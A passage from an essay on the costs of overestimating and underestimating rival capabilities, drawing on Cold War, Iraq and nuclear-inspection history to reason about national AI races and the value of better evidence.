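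Overestimating a rival can be very harmful. American intelligence exaggerated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion, and Bollfrass cites this as an overestimate that led to unnecessary confrontation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely. It adds that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past, though that is weak evidence about whether they overestimate it now.

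An overestimate can also provoke the rival. Garthoff notes that American analysts treated Soviet forces as fixed and rarely considered that their own estimates, by shaping American policy, could affect what the Soviet Union built. If the rival would respond to heavy spending by arming faster, needless spending does harm beyond the wasted money. Changing the table's entry for needless spending from 5 to 10 would raise the threshold from 50% to 67% and the ratio needed from 4 to 8.

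Underestimates have led to disasters too, as when American commanders in Korea failed to detect most of the Chinese army in 1950. Bollfrass warns that a government that underestimates a rival's nuclear programme may suddenly discover that the rival has a working weapon. The equivalent in AI might be a model that can break into the computers of hospitals and power stations before anyone has fixed their software. But many defences against such a model are cheap and threaten nobody, so a government can prepare for the worst case without believing it is probable.

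Preparing for the worst is a policy decision, and if analysts also build it into their estimates, the government hedges twice. If analysts believe the probability of a threat is 20% but report 50% to be safe, and ministers then act on a low threshold for the same reason, the government may spend heavily on a threat it would otherwise have judged remote.

When both mistakes are serious, better evidence may help more than further argument about the existing evidence. Bollfrass found that estimates of nuclear programmes tended to be more accurate where the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections were stricter. Even inspectors who only check the accounts of declared sites make it much harder to hide work on weapons.
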